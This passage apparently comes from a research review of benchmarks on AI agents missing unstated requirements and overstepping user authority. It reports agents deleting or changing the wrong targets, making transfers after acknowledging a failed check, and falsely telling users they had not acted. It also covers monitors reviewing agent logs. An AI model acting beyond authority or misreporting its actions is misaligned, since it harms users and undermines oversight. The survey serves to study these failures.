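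*π-BENCH* (2026) has 100 office tasks containing requirements that an agent can recover from earlier sessions, from files or by questioning a simulated user. It records whether the agent met each requirement unaided, learned it by asking or had to be told. The first two outcomes accounted for 67.0% of requirements for GPT-5.4 and 65.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. This score gives equal credit for inferring a requirement and asking about it, so two agents with the same score could differ greatly in how often they interrupt the user.

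### Shopping with hidden requirements

*EComAgentBench* (Du, Li and Zhang, 2026) tests shopping agents on 662 tasks built from real Amazon products. The agent finds some requirements in the request and others in the shopper's profile, and it can learn the rest only by asking. It has up to 100 steps to search, read reviews and recommend one product. It succeeds if it picks the target product or one that meets every requirement.

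The table gives results for four of the seven models. The middle columns show what share of the requirements from each source the recommended product met.

| Model | Successful | Request | Profile | Answers to questions | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.1% | 80.6% | 72.8% | 68.6% | 0.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.0% | 88.1% | 69.8% | 70.9% | 3.8 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 46.4% | 79.9% | 63.2% | 64.1% | 0.5 |
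| GPT-5 mini | 31.6% | 82.1% | 56.6% | 60.2% | 3.1 |

All seven models did better on requirements in the request than on hidden ones. They also had more difficulty with requirements in the request that the shopper only implied. Average success fell from 51.8% on requests that implied at most one requirement to 27.2% on those that implied three or more.

Claude Opus 4.6 asked no questions in most tasks, yet its choices met 68.6% of the requirements that it could learn only by asking. It must have met most of these by chance, because the products it chose happened to have the right features. In one task, the hidden requirement was an average rating of at least 3.5 stars, which many products have. Keeping to a limit is therefore weak evidence that an agent knows about it. An agent that buys offer A because it prefers the brand might follow an office's rule against final sales without suspecting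 that the rule exists, and could break it on the next order.

The test also gives agents a large hint by telling them that the requirements come from all three sources and that they must consult each one. The office manager's message gives no such instruction. Unlike the shoppers in CoShop, these simulated users already know everything they want.

### Going beyond what the user authorised

*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026) tested five pairings of model and harness on 69 kinds of programming maintenance task, such as deleting an old branch of code or restarting a service. All the agents could act without approval. The requests varied in how clearly they stated the action (four levels), how precisely they identified the target (four levels) and how much damage a mistake could do (two levels), which made 32 wordings per task and 2,208 prompts in total. Within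 each task, the files, tools and correct action stayed the same.

In runs where the agents acted, they changed the wrong thing or did more than the task needed 55.8% to 67.8% of the time, depending on the pairing. The share of all runs was lower, at 27.0% to 46.3%, because the agents often took no action. The paper's abstract presents the higher figures as shares of all runs.

Vague targets caused most of the failures. When the request identified the target exactly, 67.9% of the runs in which an agent acted were correct and went no further than necessary. That share fell to 8.6% when the request used a phrase like "the old one" that fitted several objects. In those cases the agents usually had no way to infer the right object, so they should have asked. They asked more often as the target became vaguer, but not nearly often enough.

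Agents were almost as likely to act when a mistake could affect shared or live systems (64.0% of requests) as when it would stay contained (65.5%). Ji and colleagues suggest that a vague target gives an agent an obvious question to ask, such as which of three branches the user means, whereas danger doesn't point to any particular missing fact. An office agent might ask which projector had died without asking whether it could buy a replacement that can't be returned.

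Even when the request identified the target exactly, agents went beyond the necessary scope in 31.4% of the runs in which they acted, so missing information doesn't fully explain why they overstep.

Another way to catch overreach is to have a second model review what the agent did. *HINTBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models do this on 596 logs of agents at work, 430 of which contain at least one dangerous mistake. One category of mistake is acting without authority, as when a user asks for a comparison of hotels and the agent books one. Most of the logs are synthetic, and the researchers made the risky ones by inserting mistakes into safe ones.

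Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 80 out of 100 at telling risky logs from safe ones, while people scored 91. The scores are F1, a measure that penalises both missed problems and false alarms. When reviewers also had to find each risky step and name its type from a list of 12, no model scored above 38 and people scored 73. These figures cover every category of mistake, not only unauthorised actions.

Reviewers did worse when they saw less of the log. When the risky logs stopped just after the first mistake, the best detection score was 64, and the general-purpose models were better at recognising safe logs than risky ones. A reviewer would have to do better to protect an office from offer B, because it would need to spot the problem before the agent pays. HINTBench does not measure how often agents exceed their authority.

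### Knowing a risk and acting anyway

An agent may recognise a danger when asked about it and still cause it. *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 328 risky situations in three ways. When asked whether a briefly described situation was risky, such as an agent clearing a nearly full disk without checking whether the files mattered, the models said yes more than 98% of the time. When they instead read a detailed log of the agent's actions, they recognised the risk in 60.3% to 88.4% of cases. When put in the agent's place just before the risky step, they acted safely in only 4.8% to 25.6% of cases.

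The design probably exaggerates the gap. Every situation was risky, so a model that always answered yes would have scored 100% on the first two tests. The researchers also took the situations from runs in which agents had already behaved riskily, so low scores on the third test are unsurprising. But the models could apply their knowledge of risks when the set-up required it. The share of safe runs for Claude 3.5 rose from 18.3% to 79.6% when a second copy of the model reviewed each action before the agent took it, and to 55.2% when the agent's instructions included safety guidelines instead.

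Those models are now old, but *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the gap persisted in later ones. It tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks in simulated workplaces. The tasks in each pair differ in only one detail, such as a missing account number or a failed safety check, which means the agent should refuse or ask in one of them. An agent gets credit only if it handles both tasks correctly, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

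The best models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, got 59.5% and 59.4% of pairs right. GPT-5.5 got 52.5%. On average, the models acted correctly in 80.6% of the tasks where they should act and held back in 59.1% of the tasks where they shouldn't act. Only Opus 4.7 was better at holding back than at acting.

In tasks where the reason to stop appeared only after the agent had started work, 74% of failures came after the agent had already received the warning sign in a tool's output. This result differs somewhat from Tang and colleagues' finding, because nobody asked the models whether going ahead would be wrong, and an agent can receive a warning without understanding it. But in some runs, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 acknowledged that a required check was unavailable and then made $500 transfers anyway.

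Other agents noticed the problem only after acting. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the user's rebooking instructions contradicted each other. In 2.6% of the runs where an agent should not have acted, it acted anyway and then told the user that it hadn't, so a user who believed it would have no reason to look for the damage.

The newest models may be better at following a plain warning. In the experiment by Zhao and colleagues described earlier, the three newest models never acted after a search reported two matching records. That test was small and used one kind of warning, so it doesn't show that the gap has closed. The newest OpenAI models in AM-Bench are from the GPT-5.6 series, and the other tests used older ones.

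### Where the tests agree and where they clash

Each test leaves different parts of the problem to the agent, which is one reason their scores aren't comparable.

| Test | Does the agent have to notice the limit? | Can it infer the limit? | What can it do? | Can it ask? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AM-Bench, constraints missing | Yes | Often not | Carry out the task | Yes, but nobody answers |
| Implicit Intelligence | Yes | Yes, by looking around | Change a simulated phone | No |
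| *π-BENCH* | Yes | Often, from files and past sessions | Produce documents and other files | Yes, a simulated user |
| EComAgentBench | The prompt says where to look | Partly, from the profile | Recommend a product | Yes, a scripted user |
| AgentAbstain | Yes | Usually only that it should stop | Carry out the task | Yes, and the task ends there |
| Ji and colleagues | Yes | Not when the target is vague | Change files and services | Yes, but nobody answers |
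| HINTBench | Yes, in another agent's log | Yes, from the log | Only review | No |

AM-Bench and the study by Ji and colleagues suggest that agents ask about missing information only when its absence obstructs their work. This is a problem for delegated purchasing because the office manager's unstated limits rarely obstruct a purchase. For example, the payment for offer B would go through.

Two tests also suggest that agents pay little attention to the consequences of a mistake. In AgentAbstain, Liu and colleagues found that agents declined 63.0% of the time when a task would change something and 62.0% when it only called for a report. Under the value-of-information rule, an agent should be more willing to ask when a mistake would be worse, but the agents Ji and colleagues tested were no more willing to ask in those cases.

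Implicit Intelligence reports a slightly different result. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 55.4% of the scenarios about severe, irreversible harm, compared with 45.9% of all scenarios. But the severe-harm scenarios also differ from the rest in their apps and hidden requirements. Ji and colleagues changed only the wording of each request, so their study is the better test of whether severity matters, although they used smaller models.

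Both the model and the harness affect how often an agent asks, though the studies seem to disagree about which matters more. Ji and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the model. Claude Haiku 4.5 asked in 38% of runs in one harness and 45% in another, while a DeepSeek model asked in 1.7%. They also found some effect of the harness, since one OpenAI model asked three times as often in OpenAI's own harness as in another. In AM-Bench, the harness mattered more, but almost all of that effect comes from one harness, NullClaw. Without it, models differ more than harnesses. A company that wants its agent to ask more can change either the model or the harness, but it has to test the combination.

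It is less clear how much asking helps. AM-Bench's estimates suggest large gains when the goal is missing. In EComAgentBench, GPT-5.4 asked questions in every task and Claude Opus 4.6 rarely asked, but GPT-5.4's choices met only about two percentage points more of the requirements that an agent could learn by asking. The two models also differ in how they search, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of asking.

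### What simulated users and money leave out

None of these tests involved a real user with something to lose. The shopper in EComAgentBench is a script that gives a fixed answer when a question contains one of its keywords. Du and colleagues checked 651 well-aimed questions and found that the script failed to give the intended answer to 24 of them. Real managers also misremember policies, get tired of questions and approve orders without reading them, which the script never does, so an agent that does well with a scripted user may do worse in an office.

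The researchers also decided what the limits were. In Implicit Intelligence, independent experts checked that each hidden requirement was an expectation people would share, not one author's quirk. This check makes the scoring fairer but excludes many of the limits an office agent most needs to ask about, such as a manager's private distrust of one supplier.

Tests with simulated money also can't show whether an attempted payment would go through in practice. In AgentAbstain, three models tried to send $5 million, and only the low balance in the simulated account stopped them. A real bank might have blocked the payment for other reasons, or a user might have noticed it in time. EComAgentBench avoids this problem because its agents recommend a product but never pay for it.

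The main scores also count breaches without measuring what they would cost. Suppose two agents each make 100 purchases. One breaks a limit 50 times, each time by buying an unwanted $12 cable. The other breaks a limit five times, each time by buying a $4,900 projector. The first has misspent $600 and the second $24,500, but the first would get the worse score.
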